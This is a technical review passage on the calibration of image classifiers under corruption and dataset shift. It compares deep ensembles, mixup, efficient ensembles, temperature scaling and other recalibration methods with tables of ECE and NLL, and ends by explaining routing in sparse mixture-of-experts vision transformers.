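A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. It has two equally common classes and an ensemble of three members, which are right equally often on each class and make mistakes independently. Each member has the same confidence on every image. The table gives each score for a single member and for the ensemble.

| Members' confidence | Members' accuracy | Error | NLL | ECE |
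|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 20% → 10.4% | 0.500 → 0.411 | 0 → 0.192 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 20% → 10.4% | 0.640 → 0.316 | 0.150 → 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 40% → 35.2% | 1.848 → 0.788 | 0.390 → 0.107 |

In the first row the members are perfectly calibrated. All three agree on 52% of the images, where the ensemble has confidence 0.80 but is right 98.5% of the time. On the rest, only two agree, and the ensemble has confidence 0.60 but is right 80% of the time. Averaging cuts error by almost half and improves NLL, but raises ECE from 0 to 0.192. In the third row the members are very overconfident, as networks often are on corrupted images, and averaging removes most of their ECE.

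Real networks fall somewhere between making independent mistakes and being identical. If the three members were identical, averaging would change nothing. By this argument, averaging should do little for ECE on clean images, or even raise it, if the members are already close to calibrated. It should lower ECE much more on corrupted images, as long as the members disagree there.

### Deep ensembles on CIFAR

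The Wide ResNet figures reprinted by Tian and colleagues fit part of this prediction. Compared with the ordinary network, the ensemble lowered all three measures more on CIFAR-10-C than on clean images. ECE fell by 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.013 on clean images, NLL by 0.244 and 0.044, and error by 5.0 and 0.6 percentage points. As a share of the ordinary network's ECE, though, the reduction was larger on clean images, at 57% against 43%. The ordinary network was already overconfident on clean images, by about 0.02, so lower confidence helped there too.

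Sakai and colleagues report a case in which the gain from averaging disappears on clean images. The table compares a single ResNet-18 with an ensemble of ten trained separately and an ensemble of ten noisy copies of one trained network.

| Model | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.4% | 0.0383 | 0.379 | 26.5% | 0.0525 | 1.167 |
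| Ten trained separately | 8.4% | 0.0205 | 0.296 | 22.6% | 0.0575 | 0.979 |
| Ten noisy copies | 8.5% | 0.0329 | 0.341 | 28.5% | 0.0762 | 0.998 |

On CIFAR-100, the separately trained ensemble had much better error and NLL than the single network but a slightly worse ECE. The ECE difference of 0.005 could be chance on 10,000 images. But if the single network is typical of the ensemble's members, some of the ensemble's miscalibration must be underconfidence. The members' mean confidence is then at most 0.0525 above their accuracy. The ensemble's accuracy is 0.039 higher than theirs and its mean confidence is no higher, so its mean confidence is at most 0.014 above its accuracy. Its ECE can be as high as 0.0575 only if underconfident bins contribute at least 0.022.

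For CIFAR-10-C, Sakai and colleagues report only accuracy, averaged at each severity. The separately trained ensemble was 1.9 points more accurate than the single network on clean images, 3.0 points at severities 2 and 3, and 2.5 points at severity 5. It made 19% fewer errors than the single network on clean images but only 5% fewer at severity 5, probably because heavy corruption leads all the members to fail on the same images. These networks were weak by current standards, since ordinary ResNets reach about 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

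### A 2026 test on street scenes

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They trained five networks per dataset and compared one network with the average of all five. One dataset was Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets. They made mildly and strongly corrupted versions of its test images, giving each image one corruption (Gaussian noise, blur, brightness, JPEG compression or fog). They measured accuracy by the Dice score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better.

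| Cityscapes images | Combination | Dice score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single network | 71.7 | 0.485 | 0.063 |
| Clean | Average of probabilities | 78.1 | 0.377 | 0.044 |
| Clean | Average of logits | 79.4 | 0.434 | 0.058 |
| Mild corruption | Single network | 70.2 | 0.539 | 0.070 |
| Mild corruption | Average of probabilities | 77.2 | 0.406 | 0.046 |
| Mild corruption | Average of logits | 78.4 | 0.467 | 0.062 |
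| Strong corruption | Single network | 58.3 | 1.173 | 0.153 |
| Strong corruption | Average of probabilities | 68.2 | 0.756 | 0.087 |
| Strong corruption | Average of logits | 70.2 | 0.893 | 0.124 |

Kirscher and colleagues conclude that ensembling alone does not reliably correct miscalibration under corruption. Their figures also support the prediction that averaging helps most under strong corruption. Averaging the probabilities lowered ECE by 0.019 on clean images, 0.024 under mild corruption and 0.066 under strong corruption. But the ensemble's ECE under strong corruption, 0.087, was still higher than the single network's on clean images. The two findings are consistent because a large improvement on a badly overconfident network can still leave considerable overconfidence.

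Averaging logits gave the best Dice score in every condition but a worse NLL and ECE than averaging probabilities. One reason may be that an average of logits can be more confident than any member. For example, if two members give three classes the probabilities 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 and 0.60, 0.01, 0.39, the average probability of the first class is 0.60. Averaging the logits gives it 0.83, because each of the other classes has a very low probability from one member. The argument that averaging lowers confidence therefore applies only to averages of probabilities.

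On a second dataset, brain scans with tumours, averaging barely changed calibration. The ECE was 0.340 for the single network and for both averages, and NLL went from 0.524 to 0.522 with averaged probabilities. Fitting a single temperature to the ensemble corrected most of this error, lowering ECE to 0.005. All five networks probably had much the same confidence error. Averaging reduces confidence only where members disagree, so it does not remove an error they all share.

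Kirscher and colleagues computed ECE over the pixels of each image and then averaged across images, so their values are not comparable with ECEs on CIFAR-10-C. The single network and the ensemble can still be compared with each other, because every row uses the same procedure.

### Members that are already unsure

Some training methods deliberately lower a network's confidence, and an ensemble of such networks can be underconfident. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained Wide ResNets with mixup, which blends images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Earlier work had found that mixup improves the calibration of a single network, and ensembling was also known to improve calibration.

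Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: four separately trained networks, four networks that share most of their weights, and dropout with 20 passes per image. Mixup raised the accuracy of all three but worsened their ECE. To find the cause, they plotted accuracy minus confidence for each confidence bin on CIFAR-100, using the networks with shared weights. Only the models trained with mixup were underconfident, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network. Label smoothing, which also softens the training labels, had the same effect on CIFAR-10 ensembles, especially when it moved at least 20% of the probability away from the true class.

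Their explanation is that soft labels and averaging both correct for overconfidence, so using them together corrects too far. Their remedy, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After every epoch, they turn mixup off for any class on which the network's accuracy on validation images is higher than its confidence. Mixup was on for less than 10% of the epochs for easy classes such as cars and ships, and for more than 80% for cats and dogs.

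For the ensemble with shared weights, CAMixup reduced ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points across all the ensembles. On ImageNet, the same kind of ensemble had an ECE of 2.0% without mixup, 2.1% with ordinary mixup and 1.5% with CAMixup.

Wen and colleagues also found that mixup improved accuracy on corrupted images, and that models tended to become overconfident as corruption increased. A mixup ensemble's low confidence should therefore do less harm on badly corrupted images than on clean ones, and might even help. Choosing between the two kinds of ensemble by clean ECE would then favour the one with less protection against overconfidence under corruption.

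### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training, memory and computation as one network. Several methods try to get the benefits with fewer resources, usually by having the members share something.

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let all the members share one weight matrix W per layer. Each member i also has two short vectors, r_i and s_i, and its own weights are

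W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds only 512 numbers. For a 32-layer ResNet with four members, this makes 10% more parameters, compared with 300% more for four separate networks. At test time, the computer repeats each image once per member and processes all the copies together, which made the method about three times as fast as a normal ensemble of four.

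MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) uses one network with several inputs and several outputs. During training, the inputs are different images, and each output predicts the class of one of them. At test time, all the inputs are the same image, and the prediction is the average of the outputs.

Sharing weights between ensemble members can reduce the benefit for calibration. Cooper Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, compared a single ResNeXt, a variant of the residual network, with a four-member BatchEnsemble version. They also tried AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, excluding the distortions used to build CIFAR-10-C.

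| Model | Clean error | Clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.18% | 1.25% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | 3.96% | 1.57% | 27.0% | 13.2% |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | 3.46% | 1.26% | 11.5% | 4.78% |

Without AugMix, BatchEnsemble left the corrupted ECE almost unchanged and slightly raised both the corrupted error and the clean ECE. The clean figures come from 5,000 validation images, where accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the rise in clean ECE could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10-C, averaging separately trained Wide ResNets cut ECE by 6.6 points, while BatchEnsemble cut it by 0.3. The two studies used different networks and training, but BatchEnsemble members share nearly all their weights, so they probably also make most of the same mistakes.

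AugMix reduced both error and ECE on corrupted images far more than averaging did. On the clean CIFAR-10 test set, a single network and a BatchEnsemble, both trained with AugMix, had the same ECE of 1.15%, but the ensemble had lower error (3.40% against 3.98%).

Cooper Stickland and Murray also made the members less alike by giving each one a different strength of augmentation. With small adversarial perturbations, which are image changes chosen to raise the training loss, the ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 13.2% with varied strengths and 14.3% with the same strength for every member. With random skipping of network blocks, it was 14.2% with varied strengths and 15.6% without. Error showed no clear trend. This fits the argument above, since more disagreement lowers confidence even if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate.

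Sakai and colleagues also save training time, by ensembling noisy copies of one network. They train the network for 200 epochs, copy it, add noise to some of each copy's weights, and train each copy for 50 more epochs. Training ten members this way took 3.6 hours instead of 10.4. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was within about 0.1 points of the accuracy of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, but its ECE was 60% higher and its NLL 15% higher. The copies may be too similar because they start from the same trained weights. On CIFAR-100, the version in the table had a higher error and ECE than a single network but a lower NLL. With Gaussian instead of uniform noise, the error was lower (23.4%), but the ECE was almost the same.

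Comparisons between efficient ensembles also depend on how well each method suits the training set-up. Sakai and colleagues found 82.6% accuracy for BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, seven points below their single network, while Cooper Stickland and Murray found a small gain over their single network. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) note that retrospective studies often find a simpler method works best, because the original experiments had a flawed protocol or too little tuning. To make comparisons fairer, they released tested code, trained models and leaderboards covering 19 methods. For CIFAR these include ordinary ensembles, BatchEnsemble, MIMO and dropout, all built on the same Wide ResNet design. The paper itself prints results only for ImageNet, in a figure without method names, because Nado and colleagues wanted readers to compare the methods on the leaderboards.

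### Making members disagree, and weighting them

The gain in NLL grows with disagreement between the members. The second derivative of −ln p is at least 1 for every probability p, so the gain on an image is at least half the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, half the variance is 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.51.

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, build on this. They prove a bound on the ensemble's NLL for new images that has three parts: the members' mean NLL on the training images, minus a term proportional to half of that variance, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. A lower bound therefore requires members that fit the training data and disagree about other images. To get disagreement, they take a set of unlabelled images and give each member a different random label for each one. With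 ten classes and ten members, exactly one member gets the right label. If every member fits its labels perfectly, the average value of the half-variance is

(K − 1) / (2cK),

where K is the number of members and c the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.0375 with four members and 0.045 with ten.

Training on mostly wrong labels should make individual members worse, so it is worthwhile only if the added disagreement among them makes up for this. Pitas and Arbel report better calibration than ordinary ensembles, on both clean and shifted images, with training sets of about 1,000 to 10,000 images, much smaller than the full CIFAR-10 training set. They also give the random labels an adjustable weight, so that one can check on validation images whether the method helps.

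Another approach is to keep the same members but combine them differently. An average gives every member the same weight for every class, even if one is good at animals and another at vehicles. Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices*, trained identical networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by 60 degrees. One network was usually right when it predicted "3", but when another predicted "3", the true digit was about as likely to be a 4 as a 3.

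Their method estimates a table for each member showing what it tends to predict for each true class. Because it has no labels for the test images, it alternates between estimating the true classes from the members' probabilities and the current tables, and updating the tables from those estimates. Earlier methods of this kind, developed for combining the answers of human annotators, used only each member's predicted class. On rotated digits, these earlier methods were about as accurate as plain averaging but had worse ECE and Brier scores, which shows that the members' probabilities are useful even when miscalibrated. Kuzin and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than averaging on shifted versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

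The method assumes that members make independent mistakes given the true class, which Kuzin and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the three members in the invented problem are calibrated, have 80% accuracy and are independent. Combining them by Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of 0.985 when all three agree and 0.80 when they split. These match the ensemble's accuracies in the two cases, so the combined prediction is calibrated, while the plain average has an ECE of 0.192. If the three members are identical, Bayes' rule still gives 0.985, but the accuracy is only 0.80 and the plain average is calibrated. Deep ensembles fall between independent and identical members, and treating their members as independent is riskier under heavy corruption, where they may fail on the same images.

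### Would one larger network do as well?

Many researchers credit the advantage of ensembles over single networks to disagreement among the members. If members agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, the ensemble becomes less confident on the unfamiliar ones. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) offer a theoretical reason for ensembling in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. The training data are compatible with many settings of a network's weights, and ordinary training picks one. A Bayesian would average the predictions of all settings, weighted by their probability given the data. They argue that a deep ensemble approximates this average, often better than standard Bayesian methods do, because its members come from different regions of weight space.

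Abe and colleagues asked whether a single larger network with the same clean performance would do as well as an ensemble. They used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks with 32 designs and 78 existing ImageNet networks, and built ensembles by training five copies each of further designs. They tested on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but most of their main analysis concerns natural shifts such as CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes with images from ImageNet.

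An ensemble's uncertainty, measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, is the members' mean uncertainty plus the variance between their probabilities, summed over classes. If two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mean uncertainty is 0.18, the variance is 0.32, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on clean ones, but among images with the same mean uncertainty, they disagreed about as much on both sets. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

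This limits how much averaging can reduce overconfidence. If corruption leaves every member very confident, the members will mostly agree, and the average will be very confident too. That could explain why the Wide ResNet ensemble's ECE was still 0.087 on CIFAR-10-C.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single Wide ResNet. The two had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 on much the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the clean images and about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. Control pairs of two ensembles or two single networks with equal performance were about as similar.

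Their last test used the fact that single networks fall near a straight line when their error on a given shifted test set is plotted against their clean error. A method has "effective robustness" if it does better on the shifted set than this line predicts. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, as did dropout, BatchEnsemble, MIMO and ensembles that combined different designs.

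Abe and colleagues extended the test to NLL, the Brier score and calibration, and again found no advantage for ensembles over single networks with the same clean scores. The evidence is strongest for error. The relation between clean and shifted NLL was less linear, and clean ECE hardly predicted shifted ECE even among single networks, so there was no line to compare ensembles with. Their calibration error was also based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. An ensemble's clean ECE therefore predicts its ECE under shift as poorly as a single network's does.

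The result from Abe and colleagues and the finding of Ovadia and colleagues that networks twice as wide did no better under corruption can both hold if a larger network matches an ensemble only when the extra size improves its clean scores. Doubling the width of a small ResNet may not do that. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with networks that already performed as well on clean images, whereas Ovadia and colleagues made one network larger without checking that it matched the ensemble.

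Abe and colleagues show that under exact Bayesian inference, models disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when their individual predictions are equally uncertain. Deep ensembles lack this property, which counts against using disagreement between their members to measure how unfamiliar an image is. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating the members as samples from the true distribution of weights, but they take no side on the Bayesian interpretation itself. Their result doesn't refute Wilson and Izmailov, who had already written that an accurate average prediction doesn't require such samples.

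Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble beats its own members, and they call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network on clean and shifted data. They also concede that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. But if a larger single network can reach the same clean error and NLL as the ensemble, their results give no reason to expect the ensemble to do better under corruption, and the choice depends on how much compute each takes to train and run.

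## Recalibration fitted on clean images, for single models and ensembles

Researchers usually fit temperature scaling on clean held-out images. This corrects a network's confidence well on clean test images, but only partly on heavily corrupted ones. For example, in *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and fitted a temperature on clean images. This cut ECE from 0.023 to 0.010 on clean test images, but only from 0.250 to 0.187 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

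### Why the clean temperature is too low

Suppose a ten-class network has the same confidence on every image in a set and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The table gives its accuracy and confidence on clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images. The last three columns show its confidence after scaling with three temperatures.

| Images | Accuracy | Unscaled confidence | Best temperature | Confidence at T = 1.32 | At T = 1.53 | At T = 1.83 |
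|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mild | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Severe | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

On clean images, the top logit exceeds the others by 6.79. A confidence of 0.95 requires a difference of 5.14, so the best temperature is 6.79 / 5.14 = 1.32. Severe corruption shrinks the difference to 4.39, but a confidence of 0.55 requires 2.40, so the temperature would need to be 4.39 / 2.40 = 1.83. With the clean temperature, the network has a confidence of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.21. The clean temperature is too low because corruption reduces accuracy faster than it reduces confidence, as it did for most networks in the earlier comparisons.

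A temperature fitted on clean images can also make calibration on corrupted images worse than no scaling. Ziomek and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where temperature scaling cut clean ECE from 0.132 to 0.035 but raised ECE on severely corrupted images from 0.040 to 0.183. This is probably because the network was underconfident on clean images. The fit would then choose a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including corrupted ones where no increase was needed.

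A higher temperature doesn't improve calibration on every set. At 1.83, the invented network is calibrated on severe corruption but underconfident by 0.13 on clean images and 0.14 on mild corruption. A temperature of 1.53 gives the lowest NLL on an equal mixture of the three sets. Compared with 1.32, it cuts the ECE on severe corruption from 0.21 to 0.11 but raises the ECE on clean images from 0 to 0.05.

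Salvador and colleagues found this trade-off on CIFAR-10-C with a 20-layer ResNet. They set aside 5,000 clean test images and made a pixelated copy of the set at each of the five severities. A single temperature fitted on all six sets gave better calibration than one fitted only on clean images under strong corruption, but worse under weak corruption. The test excluded pixelation and the changes in brightness, contrast and saturation used in training.

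Their other method fits a separate temperature on each of the six sets. At test time, it computes the network's mean confidence on a batch of unlabelled images and uses the temperature from the set with the closest mean confidence. This improved calibration under strong corruption more than the single temperature did. Unlike the single temperature, it also did not worsen calibration under weak corruption. A random sample of 100 test images was enough to estimate the mean. The method assumes that the images in a batch are similarly corrupted. If half the batch is clean and half is very noisy, the chosen temperature will probably suit neither half.

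### A different correction for each image

TrustMix, the method of Ziomek and colleagues, adjusts each image's prediction separately. It measures how far the image's internal features lie from the average for the training images, taking into account how much the features normally vary. A small network turns this distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows. The method then blends the original logits with a fallback based on the average logits for the training images, and a lower weight moves the result closer to the fallback.

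The whole correction is fitted by minimizing NLL on clean validation images. This can work because clean images vary in how unusual they are, so the method can learn how much reliability falls with distance. In tests on ImageNet and a regression task, removing the most unusual validation images usually hurt performance under shift more than removing the same number at random.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for VGG16, averaged over three training runs. Density-aware calibration raises the temperature for images whose features lie far from those of the training images. The order-preserving method learns a more flexible transformation of the logits that keeps their ranking.

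| Recalibration | Clean ECE | Clean NLL | Severity 5 ECE | Severity 5 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.30 | 0.253 | 1.86 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.009 | 0.28 | 0.181 | 1.56 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.009 | 0.28 | 0.171 | 1.54 |
| Order-preserving method | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.162 | 1.61 |
| TrustMix | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.164 | 1.58 |

On corrupted images, TrustMix has a lower ECE than temperature scaling. Its NLL is 0.02 higher, but that difference is within the uncertainty of the results. The 95% intervals for ECE are only just separate, and there were only three runs. Ziomek and colleagues report that TrustMix always had the lowest ECE at severity 5, or was statistically tied for it, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while its NLL gains were less consistent.

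One reason is that NLL changes little near the best temperature. On the severe images in the invented example, NLL is 2.08 without scaling, 1.78 with the clean temperature and 1.68 with the best one. Moving from the clean temperature to the best one removes an ECE of 0.21 but lowers NLL by only 0.10. A method that removes this remaining overconfidence can easily cancel the small NLL gain if it also distorts the probabilities of the other classes, which do not affect ECE.

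ECE and NLL conflict more clearly in the Wide ResNet results. At severity 5, isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped correction to each class's probability, had a lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.156 against 0.187) but a much higher NLL (2.43 against 1.47), probably because it gave some true classes probabilities close to zero.

### Networks that change at test time

Test-time adaptation methods update a network on the corrupted images themselves, without labels. A common approach is to lower the entropy of the network's predictions, concentrating probability on fewer classes. This can make the network more accurate, but the training objective also rewards confidence whether or not the predictions are right.

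Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that a network's calibration error tripled as it adapted to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C with TENT, an entropy-based method. A temperature fitted before deployment cannot correct for this increase, because adaptation changes the network it was fitted to.

They also compared adaptation methods on a ResNet-50 at severity 5, using a temperature fitted on clean data. When the corruption type changed over time, TENT had an error of 22.8% and an ECE of 0.129. SAR, a related method, had a similar error of 22.4% but nearly twice the ECE, at 0.237. When the corruption type stayed fixed, TENT's error was almost the same, at 22.9%, but its ECE was higher, at 0.227.

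Nam and colleagues estimate confidence without a temperature. They make 20 versions of an image's early features with altered "style", meaning the average and spread of each feature channel, and count how often the prediction stays the same. They lower the confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the image's content is changed. With the corruption type changing over time, the method gave ECEs of 0.059 for TENT and 0.069 for SAR.

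### A large test on natural shifts

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares recalibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts in the images.

| Task | Classes | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | different kinds of animal within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | different kinds of object within each class |
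| iCam | 182 | location of the wildlife cameras |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs replaced by sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles |
| EMBED | 4 | mammography scanner |
| CXR | 2 | source of the chest X-rays, including scanner and patients |
| RETINA | 5 | equipment and location for eye photographs |
| CameLyon | 2 | staining of tissue samples |

They trained 420 models. Of these, 240 covered six network designs, five training losses and eight tasks. The other 180 were fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of images. The five losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularisation (which penalises concentrated probabilities), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation.

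The study covered ten recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and an energy-based method that sets a separate temperature for each image from its logits. The energy-based method normally uses some images unrelated to the task. To separate the effect of those images from that of the method, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the energy-based method without them and the other methods with them.

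The unrelated images were photographs of textures, each labelled with equal probability for every class. The researchers added about one for every ten clean calibration images when fitting the temperature. Confident predictions on textures add heavily to the loss, so including these images raises the fitted temperature.

In the invented example, suppose the network has confidence 0.90 on the textures. Adding one texture for every ten clean images raises the best temperature from 1.32 to 1.49. ECE rises from 0 to 0.04 on clean images, but falls from 0.04 to 0.02 under mild corruption and from 0.21 to 0.13 under severe corruption. The textures contain no information about fog or noise, and help here only because they lower confidence in general.

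For single models, methods that used the unrelated images had the best ECE and Brier scores under shift on all eight tasks, but their clean ECE was higher on several tasks. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as the energy-based method, and the recalibration methods did not differ significantly once all had access to the images. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on some tasks, hurt on others and often made little difference.

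After recalibration, none of the special training losses consistently beat cross-entropy. Without recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was about half that of cross-entropy.

Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method they used. Their Brier scores improved most, partly because they were also more accurate. To check whether size explained the advantage, Roschewitz and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with a pre-trained one of the same size, and the pre-trained one was better calibrated. Recalibration still helped the foundation models, especially when it used unrelated images.

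### Calibrating the members or the average

An ensemble offers two places to apply the correction. Each member can get its own temperature before averaging, or the average can get one temperature afterwards. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue for scaling the average. For two-class problems, they define a score that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. They then prove that

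score of the average = mean score of the members − D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the probabilities of two members, taken over all pairs and images. If the members are calibrated, their scores are zero, so the average has a negative score as soon as any two members disagree. Calibrated members therefore produce an underconfident ensemble.

Their experiment on CIFAR-100 shows how large the effect can be with a full training set.

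| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Scaling each network almost removed that network's calibration error, but it more than doubled the ensemble's ECE and raised its NLL compared with no scaling. Fitting one temperature to the average gave the ensemble its best ECE and NLL.

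Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering accuracy. Averaging the members' predictions cannot raise mean confidence above the members' average. So if the members' mean confidence matches their mean accuracy, an ensemble more accurate than its average member must be underconfident overall.

The problem comes from fitting a separate temperature to each member, not from scaling before averaging. Rahaman and Thiery also scaled all members before averaging with one shared temperature, chosen to make the average fit the validation images. This worked about as well as scaling the average, and left the individual members slightly overconfident. In Wu and Gales's CIFAR-100 tests, a Wide ResNet ensemble had nearly the same ECE when scaled before averaging (0.0188) as after (0.0182). They probably chose the temperatures used before averaging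 for the ensemble's ECE, since they also show that individually calibrated members gave an underconfident average.

In the natural-shift study, Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three models and found that scaling each member first consistently gave a lower ECE under shift than scaling the average. On clean images, however, scaling the average was better on five of the eight tasks. The test data mostly explain the apparent conflict with Wu and Gales, who tested on clean images, and with Rahaman and Thiery, who did the same in the CIFAR-100 experiment above.

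If the ECE of 0.132 on CIFAR-100 is all underconfidence, the average of scaled networks has a mean confidence of about 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.78. Scaling the average instead raises its confidence to about 0.78. If a severe corruption lowered accuracy to 0.50 and both confidences by 0.10, the ensemble with scaled members would be overconfident by 0.05 and the one with a scaled average by 0.18. If a mild corruption lowered accuracy to 0.72 and both confidences by 0.03, the ensemble with scaled members would be underconfident by 0.10 and the other overconfident by only 0.03. Scaling the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident on clean images, which helps only if the corruption is severe enough to offset that underconfidence.

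The equation from Rahaman and Thiery gives the same answer, and it holds for any test data, clean or corrupted. On corrupted images, members whose temperatures were fitted on clean images usually have positive scores, so subtracting D moves the average closer to calibration.

Ensemble members that are underconfident from the start are an exception. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with strong mixup and tested them on Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C. ECE was 0.066 for a single network, 0.151 for the plain average of the networks' predictions and 0.017 for the average scaled with one temperature. The plain average was still underconfident on the noisy images, so raising its confidence improved calibration. They did not report results for scaling each member before averaging in this test.

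Recalibrating with unrelated images helped single models under shift, but in the natural-shift study it often made ensembles worse, both on clean images and under shift. A plausible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, and the unrelated images then lower it too far. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models with ordinary temperature scaling of each member.

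### From natural shifts to CIFAR-10-C

The natural-shift study does not include CIFAR-10-C, and its tasks differ in ways that affect calibration. In four of the eight tasks, class frequencies also change at test time, whereas every corrupted set in CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 images per class. The study's ensembles combined three randomly chosen trained models, which could have different designs. Such models may disagree more than ten ResNets of the same design, and the benefit of scaling members before combining them depends on how much they disagree.

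The ranking of methods has changed from one kind of shift to another. Density-aware calibration cut the Wide ResNet's ECE at severity 5 to 0.130, from 0.187 with ordinary temperature scaling, but its effects on natural shifts were mixed. Salvador and colleagues' method of picking a temperature by mean confidence did well on CIFAR-10-C. On Office-Home, where networks trained on one style of image must classify another, its average ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.140 without recalibration.

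The arithmetic of confidence still applies to CIFAR-10-C, because it depends only on accuracy, confidence and disagreement. Scaling the members before averaging should therefore help an ensemble at high severities if the members remain overconfident there, and should hurt at severity 1, where many images are almost clean. An average over all five severities could favour either order, so testing this prediction would require a separate ECE for each severity.

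## Sparse expert routing: how it works and how it scores

A sparse mixture of experts contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, but unlike an ensemble it runs only a few of them on each input. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver et al., 2021) introduced V-MoE, a vision transformer with this design.

### One V-MoE layer, step by step

Between its attention layers, a vision transformer has small two-layer networks, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), that process each patch's vector on its own. In some blocks, V-MoE replaces the single MLP with 32 MLPs of the same shape but with different weights. For a patch with vector h, the layer works like this:

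1. The router multiplies h by a learned matrix W, which has one row per expert. This gives one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. The layer keeps the K largest weights and sets the others to zero.
4. The K experts with nonzero weights process h. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

As a formula, with E experts,

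MoE(h) = Σ_e g_e(h) · MLP_e(h), where g(h) = top_K(softmax(Wh + ε)).

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1/E. Riquelme and colleagues found that adding this noise improved performance. The noise changed about 15% of the routing choices in earlier layers and 2% to 3% in deeper ones.

Suppose there are four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With K = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. With K = 1, it is only the first term. The layer does not rescale the weights it keeps to sum to 1, so an expert contributes less when the router's weights are spread more evenly.

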